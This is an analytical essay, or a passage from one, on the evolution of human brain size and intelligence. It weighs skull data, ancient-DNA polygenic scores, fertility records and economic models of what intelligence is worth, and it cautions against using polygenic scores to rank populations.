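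Measurement error could also account for part of the decline. Most of the European volumes are calculated from the outside of the skull, after subtracting an average bone thickness on each side. In Henneberg's figures, each millimetre of internal width corresponds to about 31 cubic centimetres. Overestimating the bone thickness of recent skulls by one millimetre would take two millimetres off the internal width, making the calculated volume about 62 cubic centimetres too small, more than a third of the whole decline.

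Outside Europe, the samples are smaller or give different results. One comparison includes 12 skulls of early southern African foragers, from widely different dates. A large series from Nubia, along the Nile, shows no clear trend in braincase size from about 3,400 to 600 years ago. Hawks himself warns that the decline may not have been worldwide.

He nevertheless concludes that people with smaller brains had higher fitness. If brain volume fell by one standard deviation in 400 generations, people with brains one standard deviation above average had about 0.5 percent fewer offspring. If the same fall took only 120 generations, or 3,000 years, they had 1.7 percent fewer. Drift could hardly explain either decline. By the formula given earlier, chance would typically move the average by only 0.14 standard deviations in 400 generations in a population of 10,000. The farming populations of Europe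 and China were much larger, so drift would have moved it even less.

Poorer childhood nutrition is harder to rule out. Hawks argues that the brain reaches 90 percent of its adult size early in life and that most of the variation in brain size among living people is genetic. But genes also account for most differences in height within well-fed populations, and he accepts that nutrition and disease explain most of the recent changes in average height. A trait can be highly heritable among people living at the same time and still change between periods because of diet. It is therefore plausible that selection favoured smaller brains, but skull measurements alone can't establish it.

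### What a halt or a decline would mean

All three explanations in the simple model predict a halt. They differ in how easily the brain would then shrink.

Suppose a fixed limit holds the brain at 1.5 litres, where the marginal benefit of added volume is 0.10 and the marginal burden is 0.02. If the burden quadrupled, the brain would not shrink, because added volume would still bring a net gain. Average brain size would fall only if the burden rose more than fivefold, the benefit collapsed or the limit tightened. If a rising burden or a flattening benefit had stopped growth instead, an 11 percent increase in the burden would be enough to reduce the brain from 1.5 to 1.35 litres.

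A real, inherited decline in brain size would therefore count against the idea that larger brains were still very valuable and only a fixed limit prevented further growth. It would not rule out a limit that became tighter over time. Poorly fed women, for example, may have had narrower birth canals, although large-brained babies could still have done more of their growing after birth.

The decline in brain size would not show whether large brains had become harder to support or less useful. Early farmers ate food that was low in protein, sometimes lacked vitamins and could fail altogether, so a large brain may have become harder to support. Large brains may also have become less useful if people could rely on what others knew. DeSilva and his colleagues looked for clues in ants, which live in highly cooperative societies. Hawks mentions the possibility that shorter connections made smaller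 brains work better for the tasks people then faced. Brains also shrank in dogs, cattle and sheep after domestication, but that could have any of the same explanations.

*Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that culture and technology did not decline as brains became about 10 percent smaller. This is only weak evidence that individuals stayed as capable, because a society that keeps what earlier generations learned can build better ships even if the average shipbuilder is no cleverer than before.

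### Did civilisation begin before evolution had finished?

The halt may also be an illusion. Perhaps intelligence was still rising, and civilisation began as soon as people were clever enough to start one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and that they filled this niche because they got there first.

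Participants in a 2025 online exchange debated whether this means human intelligence is out of evolutionary equilibrium. One thought it does, because civilisation developed far faster than evolution works. If intelligence had reached equilibrium, it would be a remarkable coincidence for that level to be just high enough for civilisation. On this view, people more likely became intelligent enough for it while their intelligence was still rising.

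The difference in speed is certainly large. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or 480 generations. Even if selection for larger brains had continued, at the average rate of the last few million years the brain would have grown by only about 5 cubic centimetres in that time, too little to see in skulls.

Another participant objected that people had foraged for tens of thousands of years before farming, including 40,000 to 50,000 years in the Fertile Crescent, where wheat and barley were later grown. Then at least ten separate populations took up farming within a few thousand years. Some, such as those in Mexico and the Middle East, had no contact with one another. They are unlikely to have all become clever enough at the same time. A more likely trigger is the end of the last ice age, which brought stable growing seasons. If people were clever enough long before that, their intelligence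 may have levelled off well above the minimum that farming required.

The objection is strong on the timing of farming. At the recent pace of growth, brains gain about 3.5 cubic centimetres in 5,000 years. If farming began when brains reached a threshold size, the average brain sizes of populations on different continents would have had to be within a few cubic centimetres of one another, although individuals in every population differ by hundreds.

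The first participant accepted that climate played a role but replied that the ice age was short on an evolutionary scale. It lasted from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, and brains grew by perhaps 70 cubic centimetres, about half a standard deviation, in a period of that length. So people may have been somewhat, but not far, past the minimum when farming became possible. If their intelligence had been in equilibrium for much longer, it would be puzzling that nobody started farming in the warm period before the ice age.

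That puzzle is weaker than it looks, because people may have lacked enough accumulated skills, or populations large enough to keep them, rather than intelligence. A single warm period without farming can't show which they lacked. The participant also argues that brain size has risen steadily throughout human evolution. That claim is doubtful if Gingerich's long pauses are real, and it conflicts with any recent decline in brain size.

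The argument from coincidence also does not distinguish between two ways in which evolution might be unfinished. The best level of intelligence for human foragers may still have been rising when farming began, or the average person may have been well below the level that was already best. Bostrom's suggestion requires only the first. In the moving-optimum example, brains keep growing but are never more than about 4 cubic centimetres below the optimum. A population can therefore be in the middle of a long rise in intelligence and still have almost nothing to gain, at any given moment, from being slightly cleverer.

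If civilisation did interrupt such a rise, the halt is no reason for forecasters to think that the benefits of intelligence had run out. Even so, the next small improvement might not have helped our ancestors much, since its benefits and losses may have been as closely balanced as in the millions of years before.

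## What genes and birth records show about selection on cognitive ability

Genes offer a more direct test of selection on cognitive ability than skulls, which show how large a brain was but not how well it worked or how many children the person had. If people with greater cognitive ability left more descendants, the genetic variants that contribute to it should have become more common, and DNA from ancient skeletons may reveal the change. For recent generations, researchers can also compare people's genes with the number of children they had.

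### A score made of many small effects

Thousands of genetic variants influence cognitive ability, nearly all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers run a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of many living people with a trait such as their score on an intelligence test. They then add up the estimated effects in a *polygenic score*:

score = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃ + …

G is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and w is the estimated effect of one copy. Two copies of a variant with an effect of 0.02 and one copy of a variant with an effect of −0.01 together add 0.03 to the score.

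A population's average score can rise substantially even if no variant's frequency changes much. Suppose 1,000 variants have equal effects and each starts at a frequency of 50 percent. If the score-raising version of each rises to just 50.8 percent, the average score goes up by about 0.74 standard deviations. Studies that look for strong selection on single variants would miss such a change.

### Ten thousand years of West Eurasian DNA

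Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people. Its 2024 preprint, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise*, used about half as many ancient people.

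Migration is the main difficulty. If newcomers with a higher average score replace the people of a region, the region's average rises even though selection has done nothing. Akbari and colleagues therefore fitted this equation to each person's score:

score = α + γt + g + e

Here α is a constant, and t is the date when the person lived, in units of 10,000 years. The part of the score predicted by the person's genetic relatedness to everyone else in the sample is g, and e is the remaining variation. The coefficient γ is the change in the average score per 10,000 years that ancestry does not explain.

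The correction makes a great difference. Without it, the score for height showed overwhelming evidence of change over time. With it, the evidence disappeared.

The next table gives γ for six traits. A polygenic score depends only on genes, so a child's score equals the average of the parents' scores, apart from chance. The change per generation therefore equals the selection gradient on the score. The last column gives this change over 400 generations of 25 years.

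| Polygenic score | Change over 10,000 years (standard deviations) | Extra offspring per standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 | +0.45% |
| Household income | +1.12 | +0.28% |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 | +0.19% |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | +0.16% |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | −0.19% |
| Body fat | −1.04 | −0.26% |

The standard error for the intelligence score is 0.12, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations.

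Selection varied over the period. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, David Reich, the geneticist whose laboratory carried out the study, says the intelligence score rose at a rate of about two standard deviations per 10,000 years between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. That is a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than half of the total increase. The score has hardly changed in the past 2,000 years.

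### Could ancestry have produced the rise?

Geneticists have good reason to be wary of results like this. The Infinitesimal's *Where are the recent selective sweeps?*, a post that doesn't mention the 2026 study, describes a 2016 analysis of about 3,000 British genomes that seemed to find selection on many complex traits. Later work, partly by the same researchers, showed that ancestry differences had produced much or all of that result. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to ancestry from the steppe herders who moved west in the Bronze Age, rather than to selection.

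Akbari and colleagues tested their method in several ways. They recalculated each score 100 times, randomly reversing the direction of each variant's effect to remove any real trend in the trait, and used the results to correct their estimate of chance variation. They also replaced the European estimates of each variant's effect on schooling with estimates from East Asia, and found that the variants that predict more schooling there also became more common among ancient Europeans. Migration within Europe is very unlikely to have caused this, so it is strong evidence that the rise in the schooling score is not simply an effect of migration.

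A test based on families gave much weaker support. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so comparisons within families remove differences in ancestry and upbringing. They can also separate the effects of a child's own genes from the effects of parents' genes on the home. Using estimates from such comparisons, Akbari and colleagues again found a rise in the schooling score, but chance alone would produce results like theirs about once in 35 to 65 tries. Family studies are still small, and this test was for schooling rather than intelligence.

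Some other studies report much less selection. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) tested 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found 31 clear signals of selection on particular parts of the genome, whereas Akbari and colleagues found 479. *Direct detection of natural selection in Bronze Age Britain* examined 28 traits related to the body and metabolism over the past 4,500 years and found selection acting on many genetic variants at once for only one trait, skin colour.

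These studies had smaller or more divided samples, and neither result rules out a rise in the cognitive scores. In the example of 1,000 variants, selection on each variant would be only about 0.02 percent per generation. The typical standard error for one variant in Akbari's data is 0.17 percent, so even in the largest study such selection would be too small to detect one variant at a time. Still, the result for body fat conflicts with the British study, so a second group should repeat the analysis with its own method before anyone relies on the exact figures.

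One partial replication, *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, analysed 3,244 ancient West Eurasians and found that a genetic score for general cognition had risen substantially, while the part of the score from a set of DNA regions linked to language had stayed the same. It used a public collection of ancient genomes that probably includes many of the same people as the original study, so it checks the method more than the data.

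### What selection was favouring

A genetic variant that helps British adults do well on intelligence tests today may have spread for some other reason, since nobody took such tests in the Bronze Age and very few people went to school. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* warns that studies of intelligence partly measure how people perform in Western education.

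Geneticists can divide the schooling score into a part related to test performance and a part related to other qualities, such as persistence. Both parts rose, and Akbari and colleagues could not tell whether one had risen more than the other.

Many of the variants that raise the schooling score today also reduce body fat and the risk of type 2 diabetes. If the genetic correlation between low body fat and schooling were 0.3 (an invented figure), selection against body fat alone would have raised the schooling score by 0.3 × 1.04, or 0.31 standard deviations. That is half the observed rise, and it would have happened even if thinking better had brought no benefit.

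Reich suggests that the variants may affect a general tendency to plan or delay gratification, though he admits he is guessing. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks offers a social explanation for recent selection in general. He argues that the people whose genes are most common today are those who stayed in the growing farming societies and made them work, so any variant slightly associated with that choice would have spread too.

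Patel asks Reich why evolution had not already raised intelligence as far as it could, since foragers had to know how to find food, build shelters and make fire. Reich answers partly that ancient societies did not prize intelligence, as the Bible and Homer praise courage, strength and beauty instead. What a society praises is a poor guide to selection, because a trait can help children survive even if nobody praises it. Patel also points out that much of the Bible dates from the period when the score was rising fastest.

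Reich also argues that each end of a trait's range has advantages in some conditions. He thinks there is "more room at the top" for many traits, including intelligence, because people already carry enough genetic variation to move the average much further, though such a shift would probably make them lose something else. If he is right about the variation, a shortage of it did not stop human intelligence from rising.

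### Higher scores without larger heads

Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on the variants that affect brain volume. Schooling and brain volume have a genetic correlation of only 0.26, so they share about 7 percent of their genetic variation, and the genetic score for one can rise without the other.

If the variants that spread did improve cognition, they mostly did so without enlarging the head, so neither the birth canal nor the food needed to support more brain tissue would have limited them. This fits Yudkowsky's view that how the brain works matters more than its size. It also means that cognition could have kept evolving after brain size stopped increasing.

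The same result bears on the apparent shrinking of brains since the ice age. If selection reduced brain volume by one standard deviation in 10,000 years, as Hawks's earlier work suggested, it should also have lowered the score for brain volume. A score that correlates at 0.2 with actual volume would have fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly three times the standard error of the cognitive scores. At a correlation of 0.1, the fall would have been only 0.2, which the study could easily have missed. The study detected no fall, which is modest evidence against an inherited decline and for explanations such as poor diet or errors in measuring skulls.

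### Why scores cannot rank populations

A polygenic score is reliable mainly within the population in which researchers estimated it. Most variants in a score are markers, which predict a trait because people usually inherit them with a nearby variant that affects it. In another population the two may occur separately, so the marker predicts little or nothing. Hawks points out that this applies to ancient populations too.

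Differences in environment can also bias the estimates. If one group within a country has both better schools and slightly different ancestry, the effect of the schools may appear in the study as an effect of ancestry. Every score that uses those estimates then includes the error.

Separated populations also drift apart by chance. If two populations of 2,000 breeding adults had no contact for 1,000 generations, their average scores would typically differ by about one standard deviation, even if selection never acted on the trait.

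Reich told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the hunter-gatherers of Europe had an average intelligence score three standard deviations below that of people today, while the first farmers were close to today's average. He describes the two groups as having different "set points". But the comparison does not correct for ancestry and has all three of these problems, so it cannot show that the hunter-gatherers were less intelligent than the farmers.

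The same objections apply to comparisons between living populations. Bird (2021) describes the conceptual and methodological flaws in studies that used polygenic scores to argue for a genetic explanation of differences in average IQ between Black and White populations. The ancient DNA doesn't support such comparisons either, because Akbari's estimate of selection comes from changes over time among people of similar ancestry, and the method removes the raw differences between groups.

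Patel says that selection moved the median person from 10,000 years ago to the 85th percentile. Even if the genetic score rose by a full standard deviation, this would be true only of the score, because ability also depends on variants the score leaves out and on upbringing, food and disease.

### Selection in the opposite direction in Iceland

In Iceland, genetic variants that predict more schooling have become less common. Reich describes a 2017 study by Augustine Kong and colleagues which found that the average schooling score fell by 0.1 standard deviations in a hundred years. If a hundred years is four generations, people who scored one standard deviation above average had about 2.5 percent fewer children than people with an average score. At this rate, Iceland's average score would fall in 630 years by as much as the West Eurasian score rose in 10,000 years.

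The probable reason is that women with higher schooling scores tend to have their first child later. Reich says the link between the score and the number of children disappears once researchers account for age at first birth. A woman who stays in education until she is 25 has fewer years left to have children, and contraception makes it easier to wait.

This is very weak evidence about foragers, who did not delay having children to attend university. The larger difference between foragers and modern populations is in how many children survived. For example, a more capable woman might have four children and a less capable one five, with their children's chances of survival differing in a harsh environment but not in a rich one.

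| Environment | More capable mother: surviving children | Less capable mother: surviving children |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (70% and 50% survive) | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Rich (99% survive for both) | 3.96 | 4.95 |

The two women behave the same way in both rows, but selection favours the first in a harsh environment and the second in a rich one. Reich similarly suggests that selection switches between favouring having many children and favouring investing more in each of a few. A negative gradient in twentieth-century Iceland is therefore compatible with a positive one during most of human evolution.

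It is also not evidence that intelligence had become useless. Education can greatly improve someone's income and health while reducing the number of children they have, which is an example of what Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance.

### Counting the children of foragers

Researchers could avoid the problem of ancient scores by measuring skill or test performance in a small-scale society and counting surviving children. The difficulty is the number of people they would need. Luck, illness and the choice of a partner make family sizes vary a great deal, and the standard error of a selection gradient is roughly

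standard deviation of relative fitness / √(number of people)

If relative fitness has a standard deviation of 0.7, a study of 300 adults estimates the selection gradient with a standard error of 0.04, or 4 percent. It could detect a gradient of 10 percent, but not one of 1 percent. To distinguish a gradient of 0.6 percent from zero, researchers would need over 50,000 adults, more than the population of most foraging societies.

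Studies of hunters have a better chance of finding an effect, because a family's food depends directly on hunting success. But a good hunter needs eyesight, stamina and strength as well as intelligence. Suppose hunters one standard deviation better than average had 20 percent more surviving children, and the correlation between hunting success and intelligence was 0.3. If intelligence affected the number of surviving children only through hunting, men one standard deviation more intelligent than average would have 0.3 × 20, or 6 percent, more of them. That would be a large advantage, though part of it might come from good childhood nutrition, which can improve both the body and the brain.

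The direction of causation is also uncertain. A man with several children may hunt more often because he has to feed them, and so become better at it. Without repeated measurements from before the men had families, a positive correlation would not show how much hunting skill contributed to fitness.

### Harmful mutations

Every child is born with new mutations. Those that affect the brain are more likely to harm it than improve it, just as a random change to an engine usually makes it run worse. Selection removes harmful mutations, and at *mutation-selection balance*, new ones arise as fast as selection removes them.

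For a mutation that has an effect in a single copy, the balance is

frequency = u / s

Here u is the chance that the mutation arises in one copy of a gene per generation, and s is the fraction of fitness that a carrier loses. If u is 1 in 100,000 and carriers have 1 percent fewer offspring, the mutation settles at a frequency of 1 in 1,000. If they have 10 percent fewer, it settles at 1 in 10,000.

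Now consider all the mutations that reduce cognitive ability. Suppose that each child receives U new ones on average and that each lowers ability by a standard deviations. At balance, the average person carries U / s of them. If they reduce fitness only by reducing ability, then s = β × a, where β is the fitness gained per standard deviation of ability. The average person therefore falls short of a mutation-free person by

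(U / (β × a)) × a = U / β

The size of each mutation's effect cancels out, because selection removes mutations faster the more harmful they are. The next table is based on the assumptions that one child in 50 receives a new mutation of this kind (U = 0.02) and that each mutation lowers ability by 0.1 standard deviations.

| Fitness gained per standard deviation of ability | Harmful mutations carried | Shortfall in ability (standard deviations) | Shortfall in IQ points |
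|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 4 | 60 |
| 2% | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 3 |

Shulman argues that selection clears harmful mutations first from the traits that matter most for survival and reproduction. The table shows this effect for a single trait, since the shortfall is smallest where ability is most valuable. If immunity mattered more than intelligence, selection would have left more damage in the brain than in the immune system.

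Mutation can keep intelligence below its best level even if there is no limit on the brain and no diminishing returns. In the middle row, each extra standard deviation of ability adds 2 percent to fitness at every level of ability and has no drawbacks. Average ability still stops rising, because each generation's new mutations undo what selection gained. A trait can therefore stop changing while its selection gradient, here 2 percent, stays above zero.

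However, the shortfall is a poor measure of how much intelligence raised fitness, because many genes work in several organs. If each mutation in the top row also harmed the heart or immune system enough to lower fitness by 1 percent, selection would remove it about 20 times as fast. The average person would then carry two such mutations instead of 40, and the shortfall would be 0.2 standard deviations instead of four, even though intelligence raised fitness no more than before.

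Rare harmful variants do seem to affect some brain traits. Reich notes that variants that raise schizophrenia risk tend to be uncommon and to have small effects, as expected if selection keeps removing them. But mutation alone does not explain well why brains grew for three million years and then stopped. Mutations arose throughout that time, so for them to explain the stop, either more of them must have become harmful or selection against them must have weakened. Mutation also cannot stop selection from favouring common helpful variants, which the West Eurasian data suggest were still available.

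### How strong selection was

The table compares the estimates by period, including the long-run rate from fossils.

| Place and period | Trait | Extra offspring per standard deviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hominins, 3.5 million years | Brain size | +0.016% | Few skulls, assumed heritability |
| West Eurasia, last 10,000 years | Intelligence score | +0.19% | The trait that selection favoured is unknown |
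| West Eurasia, 4,000 to 2,000 years ago | Intelligence score | +0.5% | Same, over a short period |
| West Eurasia, last 2,000 years | Intelligence score | about 0 | Same, over a short period |
| Iceland, past century | Schooling score | −2.5% | Schooling delays births |

If selection favoured ability itself, the figures for scores understate how strongly it did so, because a score is only a rough measure of ability. Dividing by the correlation between the score and the trait corrects for this. If that correlation is 0.3, people one standard deviation more intelligent than average had about 0.6 percent (0.19 / 0.3) more offspring over the last 10,000 years. Correlations between 0.2 and 0.7, together with the sampling error, give a range of about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. If selection instead favoured leanness or patience, the figure for intelligence could be zero or negative.

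A gain of 0.6 percent is small, and the usual drawbacks of a larger brain cannot explain why here, because variants that leave brain volume unchanged avoid most of the difficulty with birth and probably much of the need for extra food. Their net advantage should therefore be closer to the gross benefit of intelligence than any estimate based on brain size. This is some of the better evidence that a little more intelligence brought only a modest benefit, at least to West Eurasian farmers. But the variants may have had other drawbacks, such as a later first birth or weaker defences against disease, which would hide part of the benefit.

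The figure also conflicts with the earlier estimates of how much a larger brain reduced the number of offspring. A brain one standard deviation larger is associated with about 3.6 more IQ points, or 0.24 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of intelligence increased the number of offspring by 0.6 percent, those points added only about 0.15 percent, while the extra food and longer childhood would have reduced the number by at least 6 percent. With a loss that large, brains would have shrunk by a standard deviation in about 35 generations, far faster than even the steepest decline inferred from skulls. So a larger brain must have reduced the number of offspring less than those estimates suggest, or had benefits that test scores and the genetic variants associated with them do not capture.

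Brain growth had ended by about 30,000 years ago, before the earliest people in Akbari's sample lived, and the sample still has too few people from more than 8,000 years ago for precise estimates. Earlier foragers may have gained either more or less from intelligence than farmers did, but their net selection gradient is unlikely to have stayed high for long. With a heritability of 0.5, a steady reproductive advantage of 1 percent per standard deviation would have raised average ability by four standard deviations, or 60 IQ points, in 20,000 years, unless harmful mutations had cancelled most of the gain.

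## What intelligence was worth to foragers and what it is worth with technology

An estimate from ancient DNA suggests that West Eurasian farmers one standard deviation more intelligent than average had about 0.6 percent more offspring, a small gain for a large difference in ability. But this figure counts only surviving children, not the kinds of machines and ideas that engineers and scientists produce. The same ability might be worth far more in a laboratory than it was in a Bronze Age village.

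### What a doubled brain would earn

Shulman compared the two kinds of value in his interview with Patel. He asked whether a brain twice the present size would be worth the energy it used, and he measured its benefit by modern income, because modern societies reward thinking unusually well. His sum has three steps:

1. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, so doubling it adds another 20 percent.
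2. One standard deviation of brain size is about 10 percent of the average, and he counts a doubling as eight standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.25, they bring 8 × 0.25 = 2 standard deviations of ability, or 30 IQ points.
3. The return in income is "only one or two percent".

He concludes that the benefit is modest and the energy cost large.

The first two steps are roughly right. Doubling the brain also raises the body's total energy use, so the brain would use a third of the new total (40/120) rather than the 40 percent he mentions. A doubling in size is ten standard deviations if each standard deviation adds a tenth of today's average, and about seven if each makes the brain 10 percent larger than the last. The gain in ability would then be 27 to 38 IQ points.

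The third step has no unit, and the conclusion depends on it.

| What raises income by 1 to 2 percent | Income gain from doubling the brain |
|---|---|
| Each IQ point | 30 to 60 percent |
| Each standard deviation of brain size | 8 to 16 percent |
| Each standard deviation of ability | 2 to 4 percent |
| The whole doubling | 1 to 2 percent |

If food rises in proportion to income, the gain covers the extra 20 percent of energy only in the first row. Shulman adds that a return of 5 or 10 percent could have meant a huge increase in food. This fits the first row best, since 5 percent per IQ point would more than quadruple income over 30 points. A 5 percent return for the whole doubling would not feed the larger brain. But if he did mean each IQ point, the benefit in his example outweighs the extra energy needed.

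Data on schooling also favour the first row. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, compared brain scans, test scores and education in 13,608 British adults. After adjusting for height, age, sex and ancestry, they found that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with 0.4 more years of schooling, or about half a year per standard deviation of brain size (about 130 cubic centimetres). If a standard deviation of ability raised income by only 1 or 2 percent, a standard deviation of brain size would raise it by at most 0.5 percent. The extra half-year of school could then be worth no more than that, which is hard to believe. If each IQ point raised income by 1 or 2 percent, a standard deviation of brain size would raise it by about 4 to 8 percent, which leaves room for a plausible return on education.

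This check is indirect, and Shulman gives no source for his figure, so the return in the first row is an interpretation of what he said, not an established result. Even on that interpretation, a forager would not have been better off with a doubled brain. If childhood lengthens in proportion to brain size, as in the earlier estimate, doubling the brain makes childhood more than eleven years longer. A delay of ten years is enough to leave a woman with fewer than half as many children, and 60 percent more food would not make up for that. Patel adds that without a caesarean section, the birth would kill the mother, the baby or both.

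However, natural selection never had to choose between the present brain and one twice as large. A brain 10 percent larger uses 2 percent more resting energy and goes with nearly 4 more IQ points, or 4 to 8 percent more income. By the earlier rough figures, it would have to raise the number of offspring by 6 percent in a well-fed population and 13 percent in a hungry one for selection to favor it. If people could turn income into children without loss, the benefit would be about enough in the well-fed population and too small in the hungry one. Shulman describes the same close balance, but his calculation suggests a smaller benefit and smaller drawbacks.

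### How closely brain size and test scores go together

Estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence fell for decades as samples grew.

| People studied | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| College students, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 |
| 14 studies combined, 2003 | 858 | 0.37 |
| 37 studies combined, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.29 |
| 88 studies combined, 2015 | 8,036 | 0.24 |
| British adults, short test, 2019 | 13,608 | 0.19 |
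| British adults, larger sample | 18,426 | 0.28 |

The first five rows come from Nave and colleagues and the last from *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. Small studies with striking results probably got into journals more easily than others. In the 2015 analysis, the correlation was 0.30 in published reports and 0.17 in unpublished data. Nave and colleagues avoided this problem by registering their analysis plan in advance.

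Their figure of 0.19 is probably too low for a different reason. The intelligence test had 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and when people took it again their two scores had a correlation of only 0.60 to 0.69. Random error in a test hides part of any real relationship. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability:

0.19 / √0.60 = 0.25

*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* also describes the early tests in this database as unreliable and uses a fuller set, so Shulman's 0.25 is a fair value.

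The British data also allow a more direct version of his calculation. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with test scores 0.14 standard deviations higher. If that relationship held, another 1,330 cubic centimetres would raise scores by 1.9 standard deviations, or 28 IQ points. Correcting for the test's unreliability raises the estimate to about 36 points.

The figure for a doubled brain is only an extrapolation, because nobody has a brain of 2,660 cubic centimetres and Nave and colleagues report that the relationship seems to weaken or disappear at the extremes of their sample. The estimate for a brain 10 percent larger is much more reliable because that size is within the range of living people.

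Brain volume can also differ without a matching difference in ability. Men in the sample had considerably larger brains than women, but their test scores were very similar. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features, such as a thicker cortex in women, may compensate for the difference.

### Whether the larger brain causes the higher score

Shulman's calculation requires the causal effect of brain size, because it estimates what would happen if the brain itself became larger. But part of the correlation may come from other factors, such as childhood nutrition.

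Siblings offer a partial test, since they share parents and usually a home. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier studies of fewer than 100 people found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. Lee and Morris (2025) report that the 2019 study did find this tendency, for both scanned brain volume and head circumference.

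A tendency for clever people to marry people with large heads would not explain this result. It would make genes for both traits common in the same families, so comparisons between families cannot rule it out. But each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so the sibling with more of the genes for a large head would not generally be the one with more of the genes for intelligence. A sibling comparison still cannot rule out an illness that affected only one child's brain and test scores.

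Genetic studies address that problem by looking for an asymmetry. If a larger brain raises intelligence, any genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise test scores, at least slightly. But a variant that raises scores need not enlarge the brain, because it could instead improve the connections between neurons. Lee and Morris describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly associated with a larger brain were also associated with higher intelligence, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Only 62 percent of the 243 variants associated with intelligence affected brain volume in the same direction.

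Larger studies have since found more variants for brain size, and the first half of the pattern is weaker among them. Lee and Morris suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in certain regions. A lineage that enlarged its brain without adding those neurons would gain less than the correlation implies. If only half of the correlation were causal, doubling the brain would add 15 IQ points. On the first reading of Shulman's figure, that would raise income by 15 to 30 percent, which is close to the percentage increase in energy the larger brain would need.

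Lee and colleagues take their findings as a reason to consider whether selection for general intelligence enlarged the human brain. That explanation requires brain size to have a causal effect on intelligence, but such an effect does not confirm it. González-Forero's brain model, for example, produces large brains without direct selection on brain size.

### What inventors leave to other people

Even an accurate income figure would measure only what intelligence earns for the person who has it. Other people often get most of the benefit of an invention, and their gains do very little to spread the inventor's genes.

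Suppose a forager in a band of 30 invents a trap that gives its users 5 percent more food. Her neighbours copy it after a year, and the whole band then uses it for 20 years. The band gains 30 × 0.05 × 20 = 30 person-years of food. The inventor has 5 percent more food than her neighbours for one year, a lead of 0.05 person-years, or one six-hundredth of the band's gain. Because fitness is relative, the genes that made her inventive spread mainly through that small lead. Relatives who share them also eat better, and the band may do better against other bands, but most of the benefit goes to people who don't carry those genes.

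In *Joseph Henrich*, another episode of Patel's podcast, the Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich describes how such copying may work. A family that prepares its food more carefully than its neighbours has more and healthier children. The neighbours notice and imitate the family, including its recipes. The better recipe then spreads to everyone, and the family that started it loses its advantage.

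Economists distinguish the *private return* on an invention, which its inventor keeps, from the *social return*, which includes the gains to everyone else. A patent or a head start lets a modern inventor keep more of the gains than a forager could, but competitors eventually copy most products, and nobody can patent a theorem. So the income of clever people can understate what they contribute, and the number of children they have can understate it much more.

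Ideas also outlast most of their effects on the inventor's family. Engineers may use a theorem three centuries after a mathematician proved it, when the mathematician's descendants benefit from it no more than anyone else does.

### Problems that take many steps

Foragers may also have had fewer problems in which slightly better reasoning made a large difference. An example is a problem with several steps, where a single mistake ruins the result and better reasoning raises the chance of getting each step right from 80 to 90 percent.

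| Steps in the problem | Success at 80% per step | Success at 90% per step | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 3.2 times |
| 30 | 0.12% | 4.2% | 34 times |

A hunter who judges the wind correctly 90 percent of the time instead of 80 eats slightly better, but an engineer who makes the same improvement on every step of a 30-step proof or design succeeds 34 times as often if a single wrong step means failure. Real engineers check their work and correct mistakes, which reduces the difference, though intelligence may also help them find and fix those mistakes.

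Foragers did many things that take a long series of steps, such as making a bow, but they usually learned the steps from other people and did not have to work out each one. Henrich told Patel that when researchers asked the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, about their bows, the bowmakers understood some of the mechanics but could not predict how a different wood would perform, because they had never tried one.

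Knowledge and experience seem to have mattered at least as much as quick thinking. According to Henrich, men in foraging societies peak physically in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40. They run more slowly than the younger men but know the tracks and habits of hundreds of animals.

Modern intelligence tests may be a poor measure of what helped these people. Henrich regards IQ as a set of abilities that suit the institutions of the twentieth century. He notes that herders in northern Namibia need to find their way across open country, which the tests do not measure. Scores have also risen so much that the average person of 1900 would score about 70 by today's standards. It is implausible that most people then were that limited, so part of the rise must reflect skills that schools and modern work teach.

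If Henrich is right, a low fitness return on test performance is weak evidence about how useful other kinds of thinking were to foragers. It is also weak evidence about the value of intelligence in science, where people do need the abstract reasoning that the tests partly measure.

### When being slightly ahead is enough

Fitness can also overstate what intelligence is worth, as it would under runaway sexual selection. Suppose ten men compete for wives in a group with ten women, and the best hunter marries two women while the worst marries none. If the worst hunter improves by 1 percent and overtakes the man above him, he has a family instead of none, but the group eats hardly any better. If all ten men improve by 1 percent, the ranking stays the same and one man still has no wife.

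Selection for intelligence could be strong under these conditions even if more intelligence solved few practical problems. Nobody knows how much of the fitness benefit of human intelligence came from such contests.

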